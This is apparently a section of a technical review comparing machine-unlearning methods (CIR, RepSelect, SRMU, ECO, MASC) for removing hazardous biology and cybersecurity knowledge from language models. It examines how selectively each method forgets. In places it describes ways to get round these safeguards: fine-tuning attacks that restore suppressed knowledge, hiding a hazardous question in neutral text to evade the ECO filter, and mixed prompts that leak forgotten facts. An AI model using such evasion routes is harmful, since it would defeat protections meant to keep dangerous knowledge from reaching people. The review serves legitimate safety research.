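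This follows from how training computes an update. Let a be the vector of activations that enters a grid of weights when the model reads a hazardous token. Training works backwards from the loss and computes a second vector, g, called the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the grid's outputs. The update multiplies every entry of g by every entry of a. If a benign token has activations b, the update changes the grid's output on that token by:

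change in output = −(step size) × (a · b) × g

The dot product a · b measures how much the two activation vectors overlap, so the update disrupts the model's processing of a benign text more when that text's activations are more similar to those of the hazardous text.

Suppose there are only two activations, one for the general topic of viruses and one for a particular hazardous fact. The hazardous token has activations (10, 1) and a benign virology token has (10, 0). The hazardous token's overlap with itself is 101 and its overlap with the benign token is 100, so the update disturbs both almost equally. Removing the shared topic from the hazardous vector first leaves (0, 1), and the overlaps become 1 and 0. The update then needs a much larger step to have the same effect on the hazardous token, but it does not affect the benign token.

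### How CIR computes its update

In a real model nobody knows in advance which directions stand for shared topics, so CIR has to estimate them. It runs the hazardous sentences through the model and stores the activations and gradients at each MLP that it will change. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the average of the stored vectors and the directions along which they vary most. CIR treats these as the general part of the model's processing. On the next pass through the sentences, it subtracts that part from every activation vector:

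a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

Here a′ is the activation vector without its component along the average, and p₁ to p₂₄ are the 24 leading directions. CIR cleans the gradients the same way, using 36 directions, then multiplies the two cleaned vectors together to get the update. Anything from 12 to 48 directions worked about equally well. CIR re-estimates the directions after each pass because they drift as the model changes.

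CIR looks for shared directions without comparing hazardous and benign text. It assumes that whatever many hazardous sentences have in common, such as English grammar or the topic of viruses, is also used elsewhere. Sondej and Yang think this assumption is reasonable for individual facts, which are rare, but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear in many texts.

The gradients come from a loss that penalises MLP outputs on hazardous text for keeping their original direction. Sondej and Yang found that, for the same amount of forgetting, more damage came from a loss that a model can satisfy by adding a large random vector, much as RMU does. They also trained on benign text to keep the model's activations on that text close to their original values. For biology, the benign text came from general biology web pages, which are much closer to the hazardous material than the Wikipedia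 articles RMU used.

### The comparison with older methods

Sondej and Yang targeted specific facts rather than a whole field of science. They chose 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that had short answers and that Llama-3.1-8B answered better than chance. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote sentences stating the tested fact, and three of these went into the forget set. The final results cover 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, because the researchers used the rest to develop the method.

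Sondej and Yang compared CIR with two older methods. Gradient Difference trains the model to predict hazardous text worse while still predicting benign text well. Circuit Breakers turns the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. They stopped each run when the loss on WikiText, RMU's retain set, had risen by a set percentage. With a limit of 0.1%, neither older method lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 1 percentage point, so they raised the limit to 3% for those two methods and tuned them again.

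They then tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%. This attack tends to restore suppressed knowledge, even of facts the attacker did not supply. In biology, CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method did, and in cybersecurity 30 times as much.

The September 2025 preprint reports those two factors in its results, but its abstract gives only "over 30×". The abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* on the NeurIPS website gives lower factors, 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity. Such factors are unstable because the older methods' reductions in score were close to zero after the attack. A score can fall by at most 75 points before reaching the guessing level, so a factor of 80 means that the best older method's lasting reduction was under 1 point. If CIR's reduction were 40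 points, a baseline reduction of 0.5 points would give a factor of 80, and one of 1.3 points would give a factor of about 30.

The claimed 30-fold reduction in disruption is the ratio of the two limits, 3% and 0.1%. CIR was almost certainly more selective, because it did better on both forgetting and disruption. Measuring how much more selective it was would require comparing the methods at equal levels of forgetting, and the older methods never made the model forget as much as CIR did.

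In a separate set of 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that the attack could reverse only the forgetting that happened after the loss on benign text had risen by 0.1%. They conclude that unlearning is reversible because it damages shared knowledge, which an attacker's fine-tuning repairs first. If they are right, a method that does little damage to general knowledge should also remove hazardous knowledge more durably, and a large model that unlearns with little rise in benign loss may have lost the hazardous knowledge rather than merely stopped revealing it.

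### What WikiText loss leaves out

WikiText loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in articles on many subjects. If one token in a thousand concerned virology, the model's loss on those tokens could double while the overall loss rose by only 0.1%, the full increase allowed for CIR. The same is true of chemistry. The preprint gives no MMLU scores for these subjects or overall.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) partly filled this gap with a revised method. RepSelect weakens the 512 leading directions instead of deleting a few dozen, and makes a single update after one pass through the forget set. It removed facts drawn from 189 WMDP biology questions. Every method had to stop at the same limit on disruption, a KL divergence of 0.01, which measures how far a model's predictions on WikiText have moved from the original model's.

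Forgetting was measured as the drop in the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave each token of the correct hazardous answer. RepSelect lowered this probability from 16.0% to 2.0%, and the fine-tuning attack raised it only to 3.8%. With NPO, an older method that trains the model to give hazardous text a low probability, it was 13.7% before the attack and 14.8% after. RMU also barely changed the probability within the limit set by the stopping rule. The MMLU average, which was not part of that rule, fell from 64.0% to 63.8% with RepSelect, a loss of 0.5% of the model's above-chance accuracy.

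RepSelect's narrow target and short forget sentences may partly explain this result. Sondej and Yang noticed that leaving padding out of the sentences greatly reduced disruption. But the older methods used the same sentences, and a version of RepSelect that didn't remove shared directions could not unlearn within the limit, so removing them also seems to matter.

A further experiment on the same model shows how poorly WikiText can track knowledge. Sondej and colleagues raised the KL limit in stages, starting from an MMLU average of 71.3% in this set of measurements:

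| KL limit | MMLU average with RepSelect | MMLU average with older methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 to 0.03 | 68.7 to 70.4% | 68 to 72% |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 68 to 72% |
| 0.3 | 49.4% | 68 to 72% |

At the loosest limit, RepSelect removed almost half of the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy, while the older methods removed at most about 7%. All the methods were allowed to change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same amount. RepSelect also removed more hazardous knowledge at that limit, but limiting changes in predictions on Wikipedia text clearly doesn't guarantee a limit on lost knowledge. Even at the tighter limits, losses in this experiment were 0.9 to 2.6 points, compared with 0.2 points in the main run.

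RepSelect may spare ordinary virology. When Sondej and colleagues translated the leading directions into words, they got general terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", whereas weaker directions responded to details such as a technique for one strain of rotavirus. An introductory course uses the general terms, so protecting the leading directions should help preserve what it teaches. However, although these directions are important to both hazardous sentences and general biology text, they are more characteristic of the hazardous sentences. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten accounted for 19.3% of the variation in activations on hazardous sentences but only 4.5% on general biology text.

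The closest thing to a test of adjacent knowledge measured how well the model continued held-out biology web pages. The word overlap between its continuations and the real ones fell from 31.3% to 30.8%. The comparison used only 57 passages of general biology, and a model can write a plausible continuation without knowing any virology.

Sondej and colleagues also tried RepSelect on two other models, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. Their MMLU averages fell by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. These losses are so small that the averages can hardly show whether model size makes a difference.

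The reduction claimed for RepSelect has also changed between versions. In the ICML abstract of *RepSelect*, it is 4 to 50 times as large as the best baseline's, across four models. In the later paper, which covers three models and more kinds of target, it is 4 to 40 times as large.

### Changing only the forget set

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, reported scores in neighbouring subjects. They tested whether a language model could write the forget set, to avoid collecting hazardous papers by hand. GPT-4o-mini divided each field into ten subfields and wrote textbook chapters on them for four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to doctoral students. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. They compared it with lists of key facts about the field, also written by GPT-4o-mini, and with the expert-curated sets published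 with WMDP.

They applied each set to Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, in versions trained as assistants, always with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The results below are for Representation Rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, and average the three best settings for each forget set. (Some of the MMLU scores for RMU look unreliable. Those for Llama3-8B after biology unlearning are almost the same for every forget set, including one that removed nothing, and nearly match the scores of the unmodified Mistral-7B.)

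| Model and forget set | WMDP biology | MMLU average | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before unlearning | 67.5 | 59.6 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B, expert set | 28.0 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B, textbook set | 31.8 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama3-8B before unlearning | 71.0 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama3-8B, expert set | 29.2 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
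| Llama3-8B, textbook set | 37.7 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 59.9 |

Which forget set did less damage to college biology accuracy depended on the model. With the expert set, Mistral-7B lost 7% of its above-chance accuracy and Llama3-8B lost 34%. With the textbook set, Mistral-7B lost 34% and Llama3-8B lost 2%. Llama3-8B's smaller loss with the textbook set is partly due to weaker unlearning, since it lost 72% of its above-chance hazardous score, compared with 91% with the expert set. Weaker unlearning doesn't explain the difference for Mistral-7B, because the textbook set removed less hazardous knowledge from it than the expert set but did more damage to its college biology accuracy.

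The two models are nearly the same size. If one had been ten times larger, a researcher using only the expert set might have concluded that size had a large effect, and one using only the textbook set might have concluded the opposite.

Cybersecurity gives a cleaner comparison, because all three of these forget sets lowered Mistral-7B's hazardous score to about the guessing level. GSM8K, in the last column, is a test of school mathematics.

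| Forget set | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security | Above-chance share of computer security lost | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.5 | 66.0 | | 50.2 |
| Expert set | 26.0 | 26.0 | 98% | 3.7 |
| Textbook set | 23.9 | 33.7 | 79% | 47.7 |
| List of key facts | 24.9 | 51.7 | 35% | 47.7 |

The expert set also destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics, so its 98% partly reflects general damage. The textbook set and the list of key facts left mathematics equally intact, but the model lost more than twice as much knowledge of computer security with the textbook set, probably because that set includes chapters for beginners, which train the model to forget introductory material too. Sampling error alone would not easily explain the 18-point gap, even with only 100 questions. However, two models that score no better than guessing may still differ in how deeply they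 have forgotten.

In Li and colleagues' RMU runs, the loss in computer security ranged from 40% to 64% across three models. Changing only the forget set, with the model and method fixed, moved the loss from 35% to 98%. Unless researchers use the same forget set throughout and tune the settings at each model size, only a very large effect of size would stand out against this variation.

However, the short list does not work well in every domain. In biology, using it with the same method removed only 8% of Llama3-8B's above-chance hazardous-knowledge score. Zhu and colleagues do not report virology, so the biology results concern subjects less closely related to the target than virology is.

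### Selecting features when the retain set is close to the target

Li and colleagues found that RMU works less well when the retain set resembles the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* measures how much less well, using Zephyr-7B, and proposes SRMU, a variant of RMU meant to work better in such cases.

SRMU first compares the average strength of each activation on the forget set and the retain set. In its best version, the importance of an activation is log(1 + forget strength / retain strength), rescaled so that the largest value is 1. The random target is larger where importance is higher. This is only mildly selective, since an activation that is equally strong on both kinds of text still gets 43% as much push as one that is four times stronger on hazardous text.

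| Method and retain set | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU, Wikipedia | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| SRMU, Wikipedia | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| RMU, text from the same field | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| SRMU, text from the same field | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU's advantage in MMLU is 0.2 points, much less than the differences Dang and colleagues found between their runs on the same model. With text from the same field, SRMU removed 67% of the above-chance hazardous biology score and RMU only 41%, for similar MMLU losses of 18% and 20%. That is a real gain in selectivity, but both methods did worse on every measure than with Wikipedia, so using a retain set close to the target did not protect general knowledge here.

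CIR, however, used biology web pages as its retain set and still removed hazardous knowledge well. Perhaps a method can benefit from such text only if it first separates out what the two kinds of text share, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. The SRMU results include no scores for individual subjects, so they don't show whether the biology text helped virology while the average fell.

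### Finding which subjects will suffer

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to identify which subjects unlearning had damaged without testing each one. Their method, MNEME, compares a model's activations before and after unlearning on 200 million tokens of ordinary text. A small network represents both sets of activations using roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. MNEME picks out the features that unlearning has weakened or strengthened. A language model then describes the text that activates them, and a further step turns each description into a subject label.

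Kassem and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B until the models scored about 30% on WMDP and 52% on general abilities. They then checked MNEME's labels against the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. The labels were 96% accurate for Llama-3.2-3B, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 47% for random guessing. GPT-4o also did much worse than MNEME when asked to guess which subjects were related to the target. So the damaged subjects are not simply the ones that seem related to the target, and testing only the obviously related ones could miss some of the damage.

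The model may have lost a lot of benign knowledge in these runs. Llama3-8B starts with an MMLU average of about 64%, so it would have lost around 12 points if the 52% is also an MMLU average. MNEME might help repair some of this loss, because Kassem and colleagues partly reversed side effects by retraining a model on text that strongly activated the affected features.

They suggest that accuracy was lowest for the largest model because its representations are more entangled. The evidence for this is weak, since accuracy rose between 3 and 7 billion parameters, then fell between two models of almost equal size from different developers. The accuracy figures also reflect which subjects' scores fell but not by how much, so they cannot show whether any of the three models lost less than the others.

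## Blocking hazardous questions in 68 models from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters

Methods that change a model's weights have to be run, and usually tuned, on each model separately, which makes it expensive to try them at many sizes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, avoided this by leaving the weights alone. Their method, ECO, puts a filter in front of the model and garbles any question that the filter classifies as hazardous. They tested it on WMDP with models from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, a far wider range than in any of the RMU experiments. (Their text puts the number of general-purpose models at 68, but their results table lists 78. They also tested 22 models specialised in biology, chemistry or programming, which makes 100 in all.)

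ECO reduced hazardous scores to the level of random guessing at every model size, with no measured loss of benign knowledge. This result provides little evidence about whether larger models allow more targeted removal, because ECO doesn't remove any knowledge. Any benign loss comes from the filter's mistakes, and the filter is the same for every model.

### How ECO works

The filter is a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a prompt belongs to the field to be unlearned. ECO flags the prompt if this probability reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate set of questions, to keep both missed hazards and false alarms low.

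A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the filter flags a prompt, ECO adds random noise of strength σ to the first number in each token's embedding. Otherwise, the embeddings stay the same and the model answers exactly as it would without ECO.

With an accurate filter, a standard refusal would block hazardous answers as well as noise does. Liu and colleagues chose noise to imitate a model that had never learned the subject, which would probably give wrong answers instead of refusing. On WMDP, this means aiming for chance accuracy, which is 25%.

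They find σ by trial and error. Let d(σ) be the distance between the model's score and 25% when the noise has strength σ. Each step compares slightly stronger noise with slightly weaker noise:

new σ = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

Here μ is the small change in strength and η sets the size of the step. Suppose σ is 10 and μ is 1, and the model scores 40% at strength 11 and 46% at strength 9. The distances are 15 and 21, so the fraction equals −3, and with η at 0.5 the new σ is 11.5. The procedure requires only the model's answers, not access to its internal workings. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues ran it once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions and answers written by GPT-4, and used the resulting σ for every other model.

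### Scores at seven sizes

Liu and colleagues compared ECO with a plain instruction. They told the model that it knew "absolutely nothing" about a subject such as biology, should answer anything related to that subject incorrectly, and could answer everything else correctly.

The table shows six sizes of one family, Qwen1.5, and the largest of the 68 models, DeepSeek-V2, a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, about 21 billion of them active. Each cell gives the original score, the score with the instruction and the score with ECO, in percent. Utility appears to be an average over eleven general benchmarks, including MMLU.

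| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 43.1 / 25.8 / 26.7 | 27.7 / 24.8 / 24.0 | 31.5 / 26.4 / 24.6 | 43.3 / 38.5 / 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 45.2 / 42.8 / 24.1 | 33.8 / 33.8 / 26.5 | 34.9 / 33.2 / 24.6 | 50.0 / 48.1 / 50.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 59.1 / 42.6 / 24.1 | 43.1 / 34.3 / 26.5 | 37.9 / 32.4 / 24.6 | 53.1 / 47.5 / 53.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 / 27.2 / 25.7 | 44.4 / 29.4 / 27.5 | 42.3 / 31.5 / 25.3 | 59.1 / 47.7 / 59.1 |
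| Qwen1.5-32B | 76.2 / 52.8 / 24.7 | 53.7 / 39.2 / 25.9 | 49.6 / 42.5 / 24.3 | 64.8 / 55.4 / 64.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 77.1 / 75.7 / 25.6 | 56.9 / 52.0 / 21.8 | 50.9 / 48.5 / 24.6 | 64.5 / 54.7 / 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 76.5 / 54.4 / 23.2 | 57.4 / 44.9 / 27.0 | 48.9 / 46.3 / 23.8 | 66.8 / 56.3 / 66.8 |

With ECO, every model scored about 25% in all three fields. Across the 78 general-purpose models, biology scores ranged only from 22.8% to 27.2%. Extra training in a field did not prevent the drop. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model specialised in biomedicine fell from 79.2% to 23.7%.

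The 1.8- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models have identical ECO scores in all three fields, and the same three scores appear elsewhere in the full results. These models probably chose the same letter for every question. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they used ECO to block economics questions, where several models scored 35.8% because the noise pushed them towards answer D, which was correct for about 35% of the questions. So a score near 25% here means that the model could not use the question, whatever it knows about the subject.

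The instruction worked much less reliably. Models that knew more tended to have higher scores afterward, but they did not lose a smaller share of what they knew. In the Qwen family, the instruction removed 96%, 12%, 48%, 94%, 46% and 3% of the above-chance biology score, in order of size. Among all the general-purpose models, it removed about a fifth on average, both from models that started above 75% and from those that started below 55%. Liu and colleagues, however, conclude that the instruction becomes less effective as a model's original score rises.

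How a developer tuned the model seems to matter more than its size. One release of Mistral-7B fell from 65.6% to 24.0% in biology when given the instruction, while another fell only from 67.6% to 63.2%.

The instruction also lowered average utility from 61.3% to 52.7%. Some of this loss is expected in models that follow the instruction, because it named a whole field and not just the hazardous part. Yi-34B, for instance, lost 65% of its above-chance hazardous biology score and 25% of its above-chance MMLU score, whereas Zephyr-7B largely ignored the instruction and lost 3% of each. But the instruction can also lower utility without blocking hazardous questions. Qwen1.5-72B lost almost 10 points of utility and hardly any of its hazardous biology score.

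### The knowledge stays in the weights

ECO suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, since it does not change the model. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the right answers from the output scores of three models, and the probes did no better than guessing. This is expected because ECO garbles the question before it reaches the model, so the result is not evidence about what the weights contain.

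Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and intend ECO only for models that a company serves through its own interface. But by default the filter checks only the first or last part of a long prompt, so an attacker could hide a hazardous question in neutral text. Liu and colleagues suggest checking long prompts in segments and flagging the whole prompt if any segment looks hazardous.

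We therefore can't infer from the uniform scores how larger models store knowledge, or whether hazardous and benign biology are easier to separate inside them. A model would score the same whether its knowledge of the two was entangled or separate.

### Benign questions wrongly flagged

With ECO, collateral loss means that the filter flags a harmless question and the model then guesses at it. If the filter flags a fraction f of the benign questions on a subject, and those questions are about as hard as the rest, accuracy after filtering is:

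A1 = (1 − f) × A0 + f × 25

The loss in points is f × (A0 − 25), so the share of above-chance accuracy lost is f, regardless of model size. If the filter wrongly flags 8% of the questions, a small model that scores 35% loses 0.8 points and a large one that scores 75% loses 4 points, but each loses 8% of its above-chance accuracy.

What does affect it is the filter's training data and threshold. Liu and colleagues report these error rates for their WMDP filters:

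| Filter | Hazardous questions missed | Benign test questions flagged | General benchmark questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10% of WMDP | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Trained on synthetic questions | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Trained with only two chemistry questions | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| The same, but flagging uncertain cases | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

As the last two rows show, flagging uncertain cases cut missed hazards by more than half, but it also made the filter block about six times as many benign test questions.

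Like the MMLU average, these error rates cover mostly unrelated material. The general benchmarks contain 41,297 questions, so a rate of 0.7% means the filter wrongly flags about 290. MMLU has about that many questions on virology and computer security combined, so in the worst case the filter could block nearly all of them and still have an error rate of 0.7%.

Liu and colleagues say that the filter should let such questions through, but they report errors by subject only for three other filters, which block economics, law and physics. The law filter flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions (7%), and the economics filter flagged none of 114 econometrics questions. Liu and colleagues found that RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy by 76% in jurisprudence and 28% in econometrics. The filters did far less damage, though they also affected jurisprudence more than econometrics.

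The WMDP filter initially had a more basic problem. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found that it relied on the topic line that the testing software puts above each question. Many MMLU topic names contain "college" and the WMDP ones do not, so the filter could sort questions without using their content. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the filter's accuracy fell to 37%, below chance. Liu and colleagues then trained a new filter without the topic line, adding 3,000 synthetic questions based on the WMDP papers.

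It isn't clear that the scores in the large table come from the new filter. Flagging 0.7% of general questions should lower a strong model's utility by around 0.2 points, yet all 78 models have exactly the same utility with and without ECO. Identical utility would make sense if the scores came from the first filter, which could use the topic line to avoid false alarms.

Thaker and colleagues also built a filter of their own, and this gives the only figures for virology and computer security. They trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half, with Zephyr-7B as the model behind it:

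| Test | Original | With filter | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 39.8 | 28.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 49.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU average | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.1 |

In biology, the filter looks much more selective than RMU. It blocked about as much hazardous knowledge but removed only 11% of the above-chance virology score, compared with 97% for RMU. The filter also preserved the computer security score, but it missed most of the hazardous cybersecurity questions. The MMLU average fell by 4 points, more than with RMU, so many of the false alarms must have been in less related subjects.

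This filter was trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on the WMDP papers instead, it could not separate hazardous multiple-choice questions from benign ones at all. A filter's error rates on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on the questions people actually ask.

### Mixed and borderline questions

Real prompts can mix questions that should be blocked with questions that should be answered. Thaker and colleagues tested this with the fictitious writers of TOFU, pairing a question about a writer to be forgotten with one about a writer to be retained. ECO can only block or allow a prompt as a whole. Sometimes it allowed both questions, and the model named the writer it was supposed to have forgotten. More often it blocked both, and the answers about retained writers were much worse than when those questions were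 asked alone.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, extended such pairs to WMDP by attaching college-level questions from seven subjects, including astronomy and sociology, to hazardous questions about biology and chemistry. They also note that some single questions are hard to classify, such as whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a bioweapon. Changing a filter's threshold can't settle whether it should flag that question, because people would first have to agree on whether it should be flagged.

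A newer set of questions would test the adjacent knowledge more directly. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe questions each for biology and cybersecurity, matching the technical depth and phrasing of WMDP's hazardous questions. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions.

They tried five methods, all of which change the weights. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%, although its score on MMLU's high school and college biology questions fell only from 72% to 69%. Questions like these should be hard for a filter too, since the safe and hazardous ones have nearly the same style and vocabulary. The share of safe questions it wrongly flagged would estimate ECO's collateral loss far better than the utility scores do, and one run of the filter would cover all 100 models.

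## Unlearning facts and fictional authors in smaller and larger models

To find out what size does to unlearning itself, researchers have to change the weights of several models that differ in little else. A few have done this with different sizes of one model family, but none of them removed hazardous knowledge from a finished model. They removed facts about fictional authors, invented employees, celebrities, US senators and Harry Potter. (Some researchers have also varied size with methods that act during pretraining, which is a different technique.)

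*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports the widest of these comparisons of released models. Models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters forgot fictional authors about equally well, and the larger ones scored higher afterwards on the knowledge they were meant to keep. However, the larger models probably scored higher before unlearning too, so the result does not show that they lost less. In several other studies, larger models kept more benign knowledge but also more of what they were supposed to forget.

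Fictional authors are useful unlearning targets because no model has read about them before the experiment, so researchers know exactly what it learned and when. But one author's birthplace is unrelated to another's, so a model can forget one without damaging the other, whereas hazardous and introductory virology rest on the same concepts. A model also learns about the fictional authors during brief fine-tuning, while it learns virology from many texts throughout pretraining. Even if larger models turn out to be better at forgetting single facts cleanly, they may be no better at forgetting the advanced part of a science while keeping the elementary part.

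### How Margin Self-Correction works

Di Gennaro and colleagues mainly wanted to make unlearning faster. Most methods train for a fixed number of passes, and then someone has to test several saved versions of the model and pick the best. Their method, Margin Self-Correction (MASC), stops training automatically.

For each token of an answer that the model should forget, MASC compares the probability p of the true token with the total probability q of the ten likeliest alternatives:

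share of the true token = p / (p + q)

MASC limits the true token to 70% of the combined probability of that token and the alternatives. If the model gives the true token a probability of 60% and the alternatives a total of 20%, the true token's share is 75%, so training makes it less likely and the alternatives more likely. If the probabilities are 45% and 30%, the share is 60%, and MASC leaves the token alone. A second part of the loss penalises any change in the model's predictions about the authors it should remember.

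Training stops when at most 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of forget answers are still above the limit. Many tokens in an answer are ordinary words that any fluent model would predict, so this rule is stricter than it may sound. It also caps the probability of repeating an answer word for word, though not of giving the same fact in other words. If ten of the twenty tokens in an answer are within the limit, the probability of exact repetition is at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

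The comparison method, SimNPO, is a variant of NPO that lowers the average log-probability of the tokens in the forget answers, and does so less strongly as that probability falls. It runs for a fixed number of passes.

To compare model sizes, Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on all the fictional authors in TOFU. They then made each model unlearn 10% of the questions and answers. MASC suits this kind of experiment better than most methods because each model trains until it meets a forgetting criterion. With a fixed number of steps, a larger model might have forgotten less by the end.

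### Memorisation before unlearning

Di Gennaro and colleagues measured memory with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. They asked each question once in its original form, to test memory of the exact wording, and once in paraphrase, to test whether the model knew the fact. They then fitted a power law to the average scores:

score = C × Nᵃ

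N is the number of parameters in billions, and the exponent a describes how quickly the score grows with size. After fine-tuning, a was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrased ones. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so these exponents mean that it scored about twice as high on the original questions (14^0.269 ≈ 2.0) and about a third higher on the paraphrased ones (14^0.111 ≈ 1.3). Larger models learned the fictional authors better, and especially the original wording. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored close to the maximum of 1 on the original questions, so even larger models could not have scored much higher.

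A model can earn part of this score without remembering the facts, because a wrong answer can still share many words with the right one. Before fine-tuning, when none of the models had been trained on the fictional authors, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.198 on the original questions and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.425.

### Scores after unlearning

Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the scores after unlearning. The last two columns of this table come from their fits, not from individual measurements.

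| Score after unlearning | Method | Exponent | Fitted score at 0.5B | Fitted score at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, original questions | SimNPO | −0.004 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Forgotten authors, original questions | MASC | 0.018 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Forgotten authors, paraphrased questions | SimNPO | 0.019 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Forgotten authors, paraphrased questions | MASC | −0.041 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
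| Retained utility | SimNPO | 0.149 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Retained utility | MASC | 0.157 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Scores on the forgotten authors vary slightly between model sizes, with no clear trend. Retained utility, a combined score for what the model should still know, is about 50% higher in the largest model than in the smallest, and the scores for all four sizes lie close to the fitted curve. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention.

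### Whether the larger models simply started higher

Di Gennaro and colleagues report utility as absolute scores, not as shares of each model's score before unlearning, and they do not give those earlier scores for the Qwen models. If utility before unlearning had been 0.46 in the smallest model and 0.68 in the largest, SimNPO would have reduced it by about 9% in both, and the share lost would not have depended on size.

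Larger models probably had higher utility scores before unlearning. Each model learned the retained authors in the same fine-tuning as the forgotten ones, so if larger models had learned one group better, they would have learned the other better too. TOFU's standard utility score also covers real authors and general facts about the world, which larger models tend to know more about.

How much this matters depends on how steeply utility rose with size beforehand. If it rose with an exponent b, the share of utility that a model keeps changes with size roughly as:

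share kept ∝ N^(0.15 − b)

The published figures are compatible with larger models losing a smaller share, the same share or a larger one. If b was 0.111, the exponent for paraphrased questions, the 7-billion-parameter model would have kept a share about 11% larger than the 0.5-billion-parameter model did. If b was 0.269, the exponent for the original questions, its share would have been about 27% smaller.

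The largest model had far more to forget, which suggests some benefit of size. It started near 1 on the original questions, while the smallest started at roughly half that, going by the fitted exponent, and both ended at about 0.4. Removing more knowledge usually does more damage, so if both models lost the same share of their other knowledge, that would still be a mildly good result for the larger one. This argument applies to models brought to the same final score, though, and nobody has compared these models after removing an equal share of what they knew about the original questions.

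The utility score is also a poor guide to adjacent knowledge. Di Gennaro and colleagues report scores before and after unlearning for their main experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Utility, a combined score, rose from 0.628 to 0.666 with MASC, even though the model got worse at answering questions about the retained fictional authors. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.981 to 0.899, and the probability it gave the correct answers fell from 0.989 to 0.832. The MMLU average has the same weakness, since it hardly moves when the virology score collapses.

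### Whether forgetting was really equal

The similar scores on forgotten authors may partly reflect a floor. Di Gennaro and colleagues also trained a Llama-2 model without data on the authors to be forgotten, and it scored about 0.40 on the original questions, almost the same as the Qwen models after unlearning. Below that level, ROUGE can detect little remaining memory. Two models at the floor can still differ in how much they could recover, as can two models that guess on WMDP.

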